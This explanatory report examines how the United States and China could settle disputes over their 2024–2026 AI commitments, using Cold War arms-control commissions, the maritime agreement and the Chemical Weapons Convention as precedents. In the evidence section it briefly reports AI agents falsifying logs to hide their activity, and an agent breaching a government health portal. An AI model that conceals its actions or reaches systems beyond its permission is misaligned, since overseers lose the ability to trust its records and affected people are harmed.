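# Settling disputes between two states over AI safety commitments

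## What two states have promised each other on AI, and what they could dispute

International dispute settlement is how states handle disagreements without using force. It ranges from a talk between two ambassadors to a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for cases between states. In 1924, the court's predecessor defined a dispute as a disagreement on a point of law or fact, or a conflict of legal views or of interests. Usually, one state (the complaining state) alleges that another (the responding state) has broken a promise, and the responding state denies it.

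Governments began exchanging promises about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) only in the 2020s, and no two states are known to have taken a dispute over one to a commission, a neutral expert or a tribunal. The promises with the most at stake are the few between the United States and China: a sentence on nuclear weapons from 2024, a dialogue and a warning channel from September 2026, and an unwritten understanding on military AI from November 2026.

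### The US–China commitments in December 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests this declaration as a model for later understandings. Officials from the two countries had met in Geneva that May. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the delegations were mismatched because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the talk drifted into politics and trade. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, nevertheless credits the Geneva meeting with the nuclear statement. It adds that the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

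China and the United States agreed to restart their dialogue on AI at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports only that Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said an aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The September commitments came out of Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published a short passage on AI with the same two elements. The first is a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The second is an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what notice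 each side owes the other.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

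No later text on AI had appeared by the start of December. The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, but The Standard describes it as a vow to pursue dialogue on nuclear non-proliferation, without specifics. The US and Chinese militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which would be a separate instrument.

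None of the published AI passages has a dispute clause, the treaty article that sets out how the parties will handle disagreements about meaning or compliance. The passages also don't define their terms or require either state to hand over information. The only date they set is November 2026, for the next exchange of the dialogue.

### Two accounts of each promise

The two governments' September passages on AI closely match, but their wording differs. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's version, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both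 versions and shows that the next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American one and "in" November in the Chinese one.

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). None of China's eight points records such an agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry addressed the term in a separate statement, whose English versions differ. In Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the ministry "respects the US side's wording"; in NDTV's syndicated report, *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, it "valued" Washington's use of the term. "Valued" puts China closer to adopting the term than "respects", which does not imply adoption.

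The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for AI, but in ordinary technical usage the term means a system far more capable than people in almost every field. A responding state that wanted to keep an incident out of the channel could argue that a misbehaving coding agent is not a superintelligence. The argument would be weak, given how both sides have used the term, but an agreed definition would have ruled it out.

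Descriptions of the channel differ more widely on its purpose. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats. The September texts provided for a communication channel without limiting it to such threats. On 10 November, in a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Neither state would break a promise by leaving a communication channel unused, but "alerting each other" sounds like a duty to call, and "serious" limits that duty to some incidents. China's own versions also differ slightly. The Chinese text in Yicai's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) omits the word "bilateral", which appears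 in the English one.

The November accounts differ in substance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three formulations from one interview. Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", and finally said no "major military operation" would be launched without a human. Only the first formulation covers a minor decision such as rerouting a supply truck.

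China's account contains no military limit. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to a state news agency report carried by Global Times (2026). This is one leader's proposal about AI in general, and it does not mention armed forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes the same omission in the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting.

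The two accounts are awkward because they are compatible. Xi may have said what Xinhua reported and also assented to what Bessent reported. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the agreed words in their context. No agreed words came out of Shenzhen, so an interpreter would have to rely on the notes and memories of the people in the room, which each government holds separately and has every reason to read in its own favour. The nuclear sentence of 2024 is better documented, because both governments put it in their summaries of that meeting.

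### Legal and political commitments

A legal commitment is an obligation under international law. A state that breaks one must stop the breach and repair the damage, and the injured state may be entitled to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. A political commitment is a promise that governments intend to keep but that does not bind them legally. Breaking it damages trust and may lead the other state to drop its own promises, but a court could not find a violation of law.

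The form of a promise does not decide whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the ICJ treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain as a binding agreement, although Bahrain's foreign minister insisted he had never meant to make one. In 1933 the ICJ's predecessor held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish envoy. So the Shenzhen understanding could have legal force even though nobody wrote it down. But both rulings rested on definite undertakings, and Bessent's three versions and Xi's general appeal contain nothing as definite. It seems very unlikely that a court would find a legal obligation in them.

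MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that the 2024 statement was not a formal agreement and that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If that is right, a government that lapsed would not wrong the other, which might be alarmed but would have no grounds for complaint. They want the new dialogue to work the same way, as a regular exchange of technical practice without a bargain.

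Others want the two states to promise more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI development. They also quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who wants the two governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. Such promises would give each side more protection, but also more grounds for accusing the other of breaking them.

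The United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024, whereas Washington and Beijing have neither a common text nor common test results. The memorandum too is a political commitment, since the British government uses the title "memorandum of understanding" only for texts that are not meant to bind in law. Under it, the two countries' AI safety institutes undertook to build common tests, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges and share information. Later that year the institutes jointly tested new models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The two governments mentioned no complaint procedure when they announced the memorandum, and they had little need of one, because two teams that examine the same model together can compare their results directly.

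### Four kinds of dispute

Disagreements over AI promises fall into four kinds, and a procedure that resolves one may be useless for another.

The parties may disagree about what the words mean. Suppose a commander approves an air operation in the morning, and an AI system then selects and strikes targets for six hours. If both sides accept these facts but disagree about whether a human was involved, no inspection or expert would bring them closer. Centrum.cz asks whether a person must approve the operation as a whole or confirm each attack. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

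The two states may disagree about what happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The complaining state might blame an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) belonging to a company in the responding state. The responding state might reply that no such agent was running, or that criminals had used the model to attack the hospital deliberately. The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian, whose views aisafetychina summarises, warns of a more dangerous error, in which a government mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

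A third quarrel is over whose conduct it was. Most advanced AI comes from companies, and international law does not treat a company's acts as the state's merely because the company is based there. The standard rules are the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, though courts rely on them heavily. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable when it comes from:

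- an organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army (Article 4);
- a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity (Article 5);
- a person or group acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- anyone else, if the state afterwards acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11).

A private company's agent might break into a ministry's network in another state during a test, much as an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in 2026. If nobody in the company's home government ordered the intrusion or knew of it, none of the four rules applies. According to the Commission's commentary, state ownership of the company would not by itself change that. The case is different if a military laboratory runs the agent, because Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even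 when the organ exceeds its instructions. No international court has yet had to decide whether that reasoning extends to software that acts against its own operators' instructions.

The complaining state can also argue a lack of due diligence, meaning that the other government failed to take reasonable care to prevent or stop harm from its territory. That failure is the state's own, whoever did the damage. The ICJ set out the basic idea in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, holding that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others. The Commission included no general standard of diligence in the 2001 articles and left the standard to each particular obligation.

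For AI, much then depends on the word "knowingly". Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government without such a system can truthfully say it didn't know about an incident, and the dispute becomes whether it should have had one. A promise to collect company reports and pass on the serious ones would avoid most of this dispute, because a missing notice would be the government's own omission.

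Finally, the parties may disagree about whether the complaining state's reaction was lawful. Suppose that, after an incident it was not warned about, it restricts chip exports to the responding state and breaks into the company's servers to shut the agent down. The export restriction is probably what lawyers call retorsion, an unfriendly act that is lawful unless a trade treaty forbids it. The break-in would ordinarily be unlawful. To defend it as a countermeasure, the complaining state would have to show that the responding state had first breached a legal obligation, and a political promise to send warnings does not create one.

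The temptation to mix export controls with the safety talks already exists. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times. Bessent kept the military understanding separate from the two countries' competition. But if relations worsened, Washington could present such a rule as its response to a missed warning, or Beijing could stop sending warnings in response to the rule. That risk is reason enough to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep export controls out of the safety talks.

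### Facts that only one side holds

Questions of fact and attribution depend on evidence, and the evidence about an AI system divides unusually sharply between the two sides.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training records: data, computing power, dates | The responding state's company | Whether training stayed within an agreed limit |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | The company | Whether the model can do what the complaining state alleges |
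| Agent logs | The company or its cloud provider | What the agent did, on whose instructions, and when staff noticed |
| Internal test results and incident reports | The company, sometimes its government | What they knew before the harm occurred |
| Military orders and procedures | The responding state's armed forces | Whether a person approved an action |
| Traces on the affected networks | The complaining state and its companies | The time, route and damage of an intrusion |
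| Intelligence: intercepts, informants, satellite images | The complaining state | Whether the other government knew or gave orders |

The complaining state can usually prove that it suffered harm but has trouble proving what caused it. The responding state is better placed to find the cause but may prefer not to. Both have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence, because model weights are a commercial and military asset that anyone with access can copy in full, and intelligence can expose its source. Triolo expects that how long the incident channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

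The responding government may also be poorly informed, since the company has the records, and those records may be false. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents built with OpenAI models tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. A government could in good faith hand over every log it obtained and still mislead the other side. The two sides could compare the agent's logs with the traces on the victim's network, but both would have to disclose information to do so.

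The Shenzhen understanding is the hardest of the promises to check from outside. A satellite can photograph a strike but cannot show whether an officer authorised it. Only the responding state's armed forces would have a record of that, and they would be reluctant to show a rival how they make decisions.

### The means of settlement in Article 33

The absence of a dispute clause does not leave the two governments free of all duties. Article 2 of the UN Charter requires every member to settle international disputes by peaceful means. Article 33 applies to disputes that are likely to endanger peace and security if they continue, and requires the parties to seek a solution first by means of their own choice. It names these:

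- negotiation, in which the parties talk without a third party;
- enquiry, in which an outside body establishes the facts;
- mediation, in which a third party helps them to negotiate and may suggest terms;
- conciliation, in which a third party examines the dispute formally and proposes terms that either side may refuse;
- arbitration, in which a panel chosen for the case gives a binding award;
- judicial settlement, in which a standing court such as the ICJ gives a binding judgment;
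- resort to regional agencies or arrangements.

The parties have less control over the outcome as the list moves from negotiation to the courts, but they need not try each procedure in turn. The duty to seek a solution does not oblige a state to accept any particular procedure. Arbitration and judicial settlement both require the parties' consent, given either for the specific case or in advance.

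The choice of method depends on the kind of dispute and the kind of promise. Judges apply international law, as do arbitrators unless the parties instruct them otherwise, so they have little to decide when a commitment is purely political. Investigators in an enquiry can still establish whether an agent entered a hospital's network, even if no one had a legal duty to report it. A dispute over the meaning of "involved" needs people with the authority to agree on a definition, so negotiation or conciliation is likely to suit it better.

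Politics narrows the choice further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose work aisafetychina also summarises, wrote in May that China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. Kratsios's objection would apply to an international court, and Cai's to an inspectorate designed by the United States. Neither objection applies to a body that the two governments staff and run jointly, as they did with the arms control commissions of the Cold War.

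## Joint commissions of the two governments

The United States and the Soviet Union created the first of those bodies, the Standing Consultative Commission, in December 1972. It oversaw the two agreements from their first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I): the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for such missiles. Neither agreement let one country send inspectors into the other. Each government monitored the other with satellites and other national technical means, decided for itself whether the other was complying, and took its doubts to the commission. The commission also oversaw a 1971 agreement that the two governments would warn each other of nuclear accidents, so its officials handled these warnings as well as accusations.

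### How the Standing Consultative Commission worked

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a hearing with two American commissioners, contains the commission's founding papers. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy and brought whatever advisers it wanted. The two sides met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The commissioners took turns chairing and could write to each other between sessions. The commission had no neutral member and took no votes, so it could adopt only what both sides accepted. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

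Two of the rules made it easier to complain. A commissioner could raise any matter within the commission's field at a meeting, even without the other commissioner's consent. The ABM Treaty also let the commission consider "related situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as questions of compliance, so a government could ask about something odd without alleging a breach. But the duty to answer was weak, because each side supplied information "on a voluntary basis".

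The delegates had little freedom. The American side worked from instructions that the President had approved, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). If intelligence analysts noticed something suspicious, an interagency group studied it and the President decided whether to raise it in Geneva. A senior intelligence officer sat with the delegation to protect sources. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the senators he could tell from the Soviet replies that his questions also reached top officials in Moscow.

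The commission spent most of its sessions on practical procedures and only a small part of its time on accusations. The procedures included detailed rules for dismantling old missile launchers, which made later complaints easier to settle. In 1976 the Soviets fell behind in dismantling 41 launchers and admitted it before the Americans could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed not to start sea trials of submarines carrying replacement launchers until then. According to the State Department's account, which the committee printed with the hearing, they met both conditions. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson claimed that the work was not finished until October.

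By 1979 the Americans had raised eight questions about compliance and the Soviets at least five. In several cases the responding state changed its behaviour without admitting anything. In 1973 and 1974, for example, American sensors detected a Soviet air defence radar that appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which could have been a forbidden test of missile defence. Moscow denied this and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety. The tracking stopped soon after the Americans raised the matter.

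The United States behaved similarly over the shelters it put above its Minuteman missile silos during construction. The Soviets said the shelters were deliberately hiding the silos from satellites. The United States replied that they kept the weather out, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. The two governments then agreed in the SALT II treaty to ban shelters that hinder satellite monitoring.

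The Soviets also wanted the number of complaints to look even. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, testified that if Soviet conduct began to dominate the agenda, Moscow would find something for the Americans to defend. Graybeal attributed one Soviet complaint, about 177 disused American launchers, partly to this motive. A US–China commission on AI should expect the same, and would need enough technical staff to tell real complaints from those raised to even the count.

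The commission could not supply a rule that the negotiators had failed to agree on. The Interim Agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but gave no numerical definition of "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation declared its own definition, which the Soviets did not accept. They later deployed the SS-19, which was larger than that definition allowed for a light missile. The commission discussed the issue in 1975 and then left it to the SALT II negotiators, who agreed on a dividing line. Graybeal advised the senators that unilateral statements do not bind the other side and that silence does not mean agreement. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding is so far also a unilateral statement.

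### The later commissions

Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, trace the joint commission through the treaties that followed. Each treaty had one, but none had an independent organisation that could collect data or rule on a dispute. The later commissions had more shared information, and their timetables differed.

| Commission | Treaty | Meetings | Shared information |
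|---|---|---|---|
| Special Verification Commission | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | When either side asked | Data exchanges, and inspections until 2001 |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | When either side asked | Data exchanges and inspections |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START, 2010 | At least twice a year, unless both agreed otherwise | Data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

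After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined the INF and START commissions alongside Russia.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States could see where the radar was, but it had to rely on the Soviet government, which held the plans, to explain what it was for.

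The United States raised the radar at the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983 and made its accusation public the following year. The Soviet Union answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. It also complained about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in that complaint, but the Soviet Union never got the United States to drop its own complaint in exchange.

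In 1987 the Soviets let three members of Congress visit the radar site. The visitors largely agreed that the radar would be useless for directing a missile defence, but they confirmed that its location and direction conflicted with the treaty, and they doubted that it could track satellites well. Soviet representatives had to concede in the commission that it could not. Moscow suggested freezing construction or turning the radar to another use, but the Americans insisted that it come down. In September 1989, six years after the dispute began, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it in a letter to President George H. W. Bush.

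The Soviet leadership gave way because it wanted START more than it wanted the radar. American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, by the Russian analyst Stefanovich, argues that Moscow also feared the United States would otherwise leave the ABM Treaty and be free to build its own missile defence. The United States left the treaty anyway in 2002. Politics decided the outcome, but the two sides had long been arguing about the same set of facts.

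That would be harder with AI. A satellite can find a data centre as easily as it can find a radar, but it can't show what a model did inside, which is what the two governments would usually be arguing about. A visit by three legislators would settle very little unless they brought engineers and could see the logs.

### The red box

START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. It also required a new type to differ substantially from the old one, so that a government couldn't evade the rule by renaming a missile. In the 2000s, Russia's older multiple-warhead missiles were wearing out, and the only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

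Both governments knew that the two missiles were essentially identical, so neither had a secret to protect. Washington apparently chose not to object. In the START commission, the parties agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher distinctively, with paint or something similar, and attach a red-painted box to the front of its missile container so that inspectors could tell the two types apart. The commission recorded the arrangement in December 2007, the year the RS-24 was first tested.

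Podvig and Woolf count this as a success for flexibility, and it did keep inspections running until START expired in 2009. But the commission settled the dispute by agreeing on wording that both governments could accept, not by finding that Russia had complied in any ordinary sense. Russia could now deploy hundreds of warheads that the treaty would otherwise have prohibited. A court would have found it harder to accept the box as a real difference.

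Officials from Washington and Beijing could use the same freedom to decide that an embarrassing episode was not a "serious" AI incident. That decision might keep the channel open, but it would also mislead anyone who relied on the published promise, including other countries whose networks the same AI system might attack next.

### The 9M729 missile and Moscow's complaint about drones

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. A government could therefore test a naval cruise missile at long range from a fixed launcher on land, but could not then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile ground launcher. The United States accused Russia of breaking this rule with the 9M729. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests used a different missile.

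The question was whether two missiles were the same, and Russia had the missiles and the test records. The United States had intelligence that it considered conclusive, but showed it only to some of its NATO allies. The inspections that might have helped answer it had ended in 2001.

The dispute took six years, as Krasnoyarsk had:

- In 2013 American diplomats raised the matter privately, and in 2014 Washington made the accusation public.
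- In late 2016 the INF commission held its first formal meeting on it.
- In late 2017 the United States named the missile.
- In November 2018 it publicly explained how it thought Russia had broken the treaty.
- In February 2019 it gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

Neither government offered enough to settle the dispute, and by the end neither wanted the treaty enough to save it. The Obama administration wanted talks about returning to compliance, but apparently only if Russia first admitted the violation, and Moscow replied that it hadn't been told clearly what it was supposed to admit. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed the missile's launcher and canister to foreign officers and journalists near Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not show how far a missile flies. Podvig and Woolf think Russia virtually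 certainly knew which missile was in question. They also criticise Washington for presenting its case slowly and piecemeal, and for spending years outside the commission.

Russia had complaints too, and Stefanovich objects to the idea that it invented them in response to American ones. When the United States tested a Predator drone that could fire missiles, around 2001, Russia argued in the INF commission that such an aircraft met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The argument had some basis, because the definition covered uncrewed, self-propelled weapon carriers that fly on aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that a drone, unlike a missile, returns after its flight.

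The complaining state did not need secret evidence, because the drone's existence was public and the dispute was about what the treaty's wording covered. Even so, the commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016. The Russian government blamed American unwillingness to discuss its concerns. Stefanovich relies heavily on Russian official statements here, so his account of who was willing to talk calls for some caution, but the thirteen-year gap reflects badly on both sides. They had not settled the question of drones when the treaty ended.

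AI agreements are likely to suffer from both problems. Developers change their systems every few months, so a definition that fits today's agents may fit the next products badly. The two states might also dispute whether the model that attacked a hospital is the one a company tested and reported, much like the argument about the two missiles. Comparing the weights could settle the question, but the responding state would have to allow the comparison.

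### How New START's commission stopped meeting

New START restored the fixed timetable that the INF commission had lacked, but this did not help for long. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and New START's commission met for the last time in October 2021. They arranged a session in Cairo for late November 2022 to discuss restarting inspections, but Russia called it off shortly beforehand. Russian officials linked the decision to American support for Ukraine.

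In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections and by refusing to convene the commission. The second violation was unusually easy to prove because it required no intelligence gathering. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February, but promised to respect the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data and notifications in response, calling these steps countermeasures. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

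A government can still refuse to meet when it has a duty to do so, but its refusal is a clear breach that the other government can cite. The two governments must set out the consequences of such a breach in the complaint procedure.

### Did privacy help, or did it let violations drag on?

The two commissioners at the 1979 hearing credited privacy with much of what they had achieved. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets would tolerate almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to public accusations. Graybeal said that privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. The radar and the Minuteman shelters fit this account, because in both cases a government could stop doing something without appearing to admit a violation.

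Senator Edmund Muskie said the public would sooner believe a specific charge than a general assurance that the commission had resolved everything. Senator John Glenn suspected that an administration that had worked hard to sell a treaty would be reluctant to report breaches of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered doubt would harm the treaty more than an early complaint. But the witnesses who praised the commission had run it, and they testified while the Senate was considering SALT II, which would have given it more work.

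Nine years later, Graybeal sounded less satisfied. He and Krepon wrote in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988) that the commission had not satisfactorily resolved Krasnoyarsk and other disputes, and that these problems had contributed to President Reagan's 1986 decision to stop observing the SALT limits.

Privacy probably doesn't explain the delay, though. The Krasnoyarsk accusation was public from 1984, and Moscow held out for another five years. The United States argued its INF case in public from 2014 and had no more success. Privacy does seem to have made small concessions easier. But when the responding state had a large stake in what it was doing, as the Soviets did in a half-built radar, it held out both in private talks in Geneva and in public.

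Publicity also lets outsiders check that their own government has not settled for too little. Graybeal suggested keeping a matter private while it was under discussion and then reconsidering whether to publish the result. In practice, six committees of Congress received the understandings the commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings where American officials decided what to raise. Graybeal said the Americans had made clear during the negotiations that, despite the privacy rule, no commissioner could veto a decision by Washington to publish.

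Graybeal's compromise looks about right for AI. A company will speak more freely about a failed safeguard if its account does not appear in the press right away. But other users of the same model may need a warning quickly, and the commission should not be able to delay it until the diplomats have finished.

### The maritime agreement and a proposed AI dialogue

The United States and China already have a more modest joint body. Their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents between their ships and aircraft. It provides for an annual meeting of officers and officials, for working groups, and for special meetings if both sides agree. The participants discuss safe practice at sea but have no power to decide who was at fault in an accident.

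In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot. Diplomats negotiated the crew's release outside the maritime agreement. Officials held a special meeting under the agreement in Guam that September to discuss how to avoid another collision, but they did not settle who had caused this one.

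The meetings have also depended on the wider relationship between the two countries. China did not attend the session planned for December 2020, after a quarrel over the agenda. It cancelled the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The agreement has still lasted more than 25 years, far longer than most US–China dialogues, perhaps because it requires so little.

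Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take this agreement as a model. Their proposal comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of it. The new dialogue would have four tasks:

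- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- exchanging information routinely, including on each country's domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

A coordinating group under appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the two governments would introduce in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover civilian and military matters. Existing defence channels, including the maritime agreement, would handle military AI in the physical world. The Standing Consultative Commission did not include companies, but they would be valuable here because they have the logs.

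Choosing the officials would be harder. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or offices with something to contribute and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or risk diplomacy with other countries. China has a different version of the same problem. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, which would avoid a repeat of the 2024 Geneva talks. The arms control commissions had this mixture, but every American complaint also rested on a presidential decision. Without a way to get decisions from its government, an AI delegation with experts would only exchange information.

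The dialogue could handle a warning fairly well. The government that sends one has already chosen to share the information, so the two sides mainly need common terms, a working line and someone to answer it. There may be no answer. Karson Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and after the Hainan collision. The separate military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, which would be too slow to help against an AI agent spreading between networks. Elmgren and Koh suggest civilian hosts and regular non-emergency exchanges, so that the people on each end know each other before anything goes wrong.

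Elmgren and Koh deliberately leave attribution and intelligence exchange out of their channel, and want governments to take up clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents elsewhere. This is sensible because a government that expects blame will hesitate to report an accident. But it would often be unclear at first whether an incident belongs in the channel. A victim that does not yet know the cause will have to ask, and the other government will hear the question as an accusation, whatever the rules call it.

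The fourth task in Godek and Elmgren's plan, the review after an incident, comes closest to filling this gap. It could cover when a company noticed that its agent had escaped and whether the company told its government. To deal with an accusation, the dialogue would also need something like the old commission's rule that either side could raise an ambiguous situation without the other's consent, and an understanding that a question is not a finding of breach. China and the United States could then ask about agents from each other's companies before either had decided to call an incident an attack. Answers would still be voluntary, and the company's engineers would be protecting their employer's interests as well as their government's.

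## Complaints, deadlines and deadlock

Some treaties require states to answer each other's questions. Under *Article IX* of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any of the 193 member states may ask another to clear up a doubt about its compliance. The other state must reply as soon as it can, and within 10 days. It must give enough information to answer the doubt and explain how that information resolves it, so a bare denial is not enough. As in the Standing Consultative Commission, the asking state need not allege a breach, because the article also covers ambiguous matters.

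### An answer in ten days, and inspection by right

A state can also put its question through the convention's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The complaint then moves through these steps:

1. The Director-General, who heads the permanent staff, forwards the question within 24 hours.
2. The responding state answers within 10 days of receiving it, and the Council passes the answer on within another 24 hours.
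3. If the complaining state finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may then have experts examine the available data and write a factual report.
4. If that does not satisfy the complaining state either, it can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend measures.

After 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the complaining state can also request a special conference of all the members, though a third of them must support it. The responding state cannot veto any of these steps. But the special sessions can only make recommendations. The Council also tells every member about each request, so the two states lose the privacy that the Cold War commissioners valued.

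In October 2021, 45 states used the ten-day rule to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten days, but it denied responsibility and put its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The 45 states complained that Russia had not answered their questions.

An AI agreement with the same rule would probably face the same tactic. Unless domestic law required companies to hand over their logs within days, the responding government would often have to miss the deadline or reply without knowing the facts.

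The convention also has a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand, without first asking for clarification, that the convention's inspectors visit a site on another member's territory. The Director-General gives the responding state at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. That state must let the team in, but it may use managed access to protect unrelated secrets.

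The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The Council can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Three-quarters of all its members must agree, which means 31 of 41 votes, and neither of the two states involved may vote.

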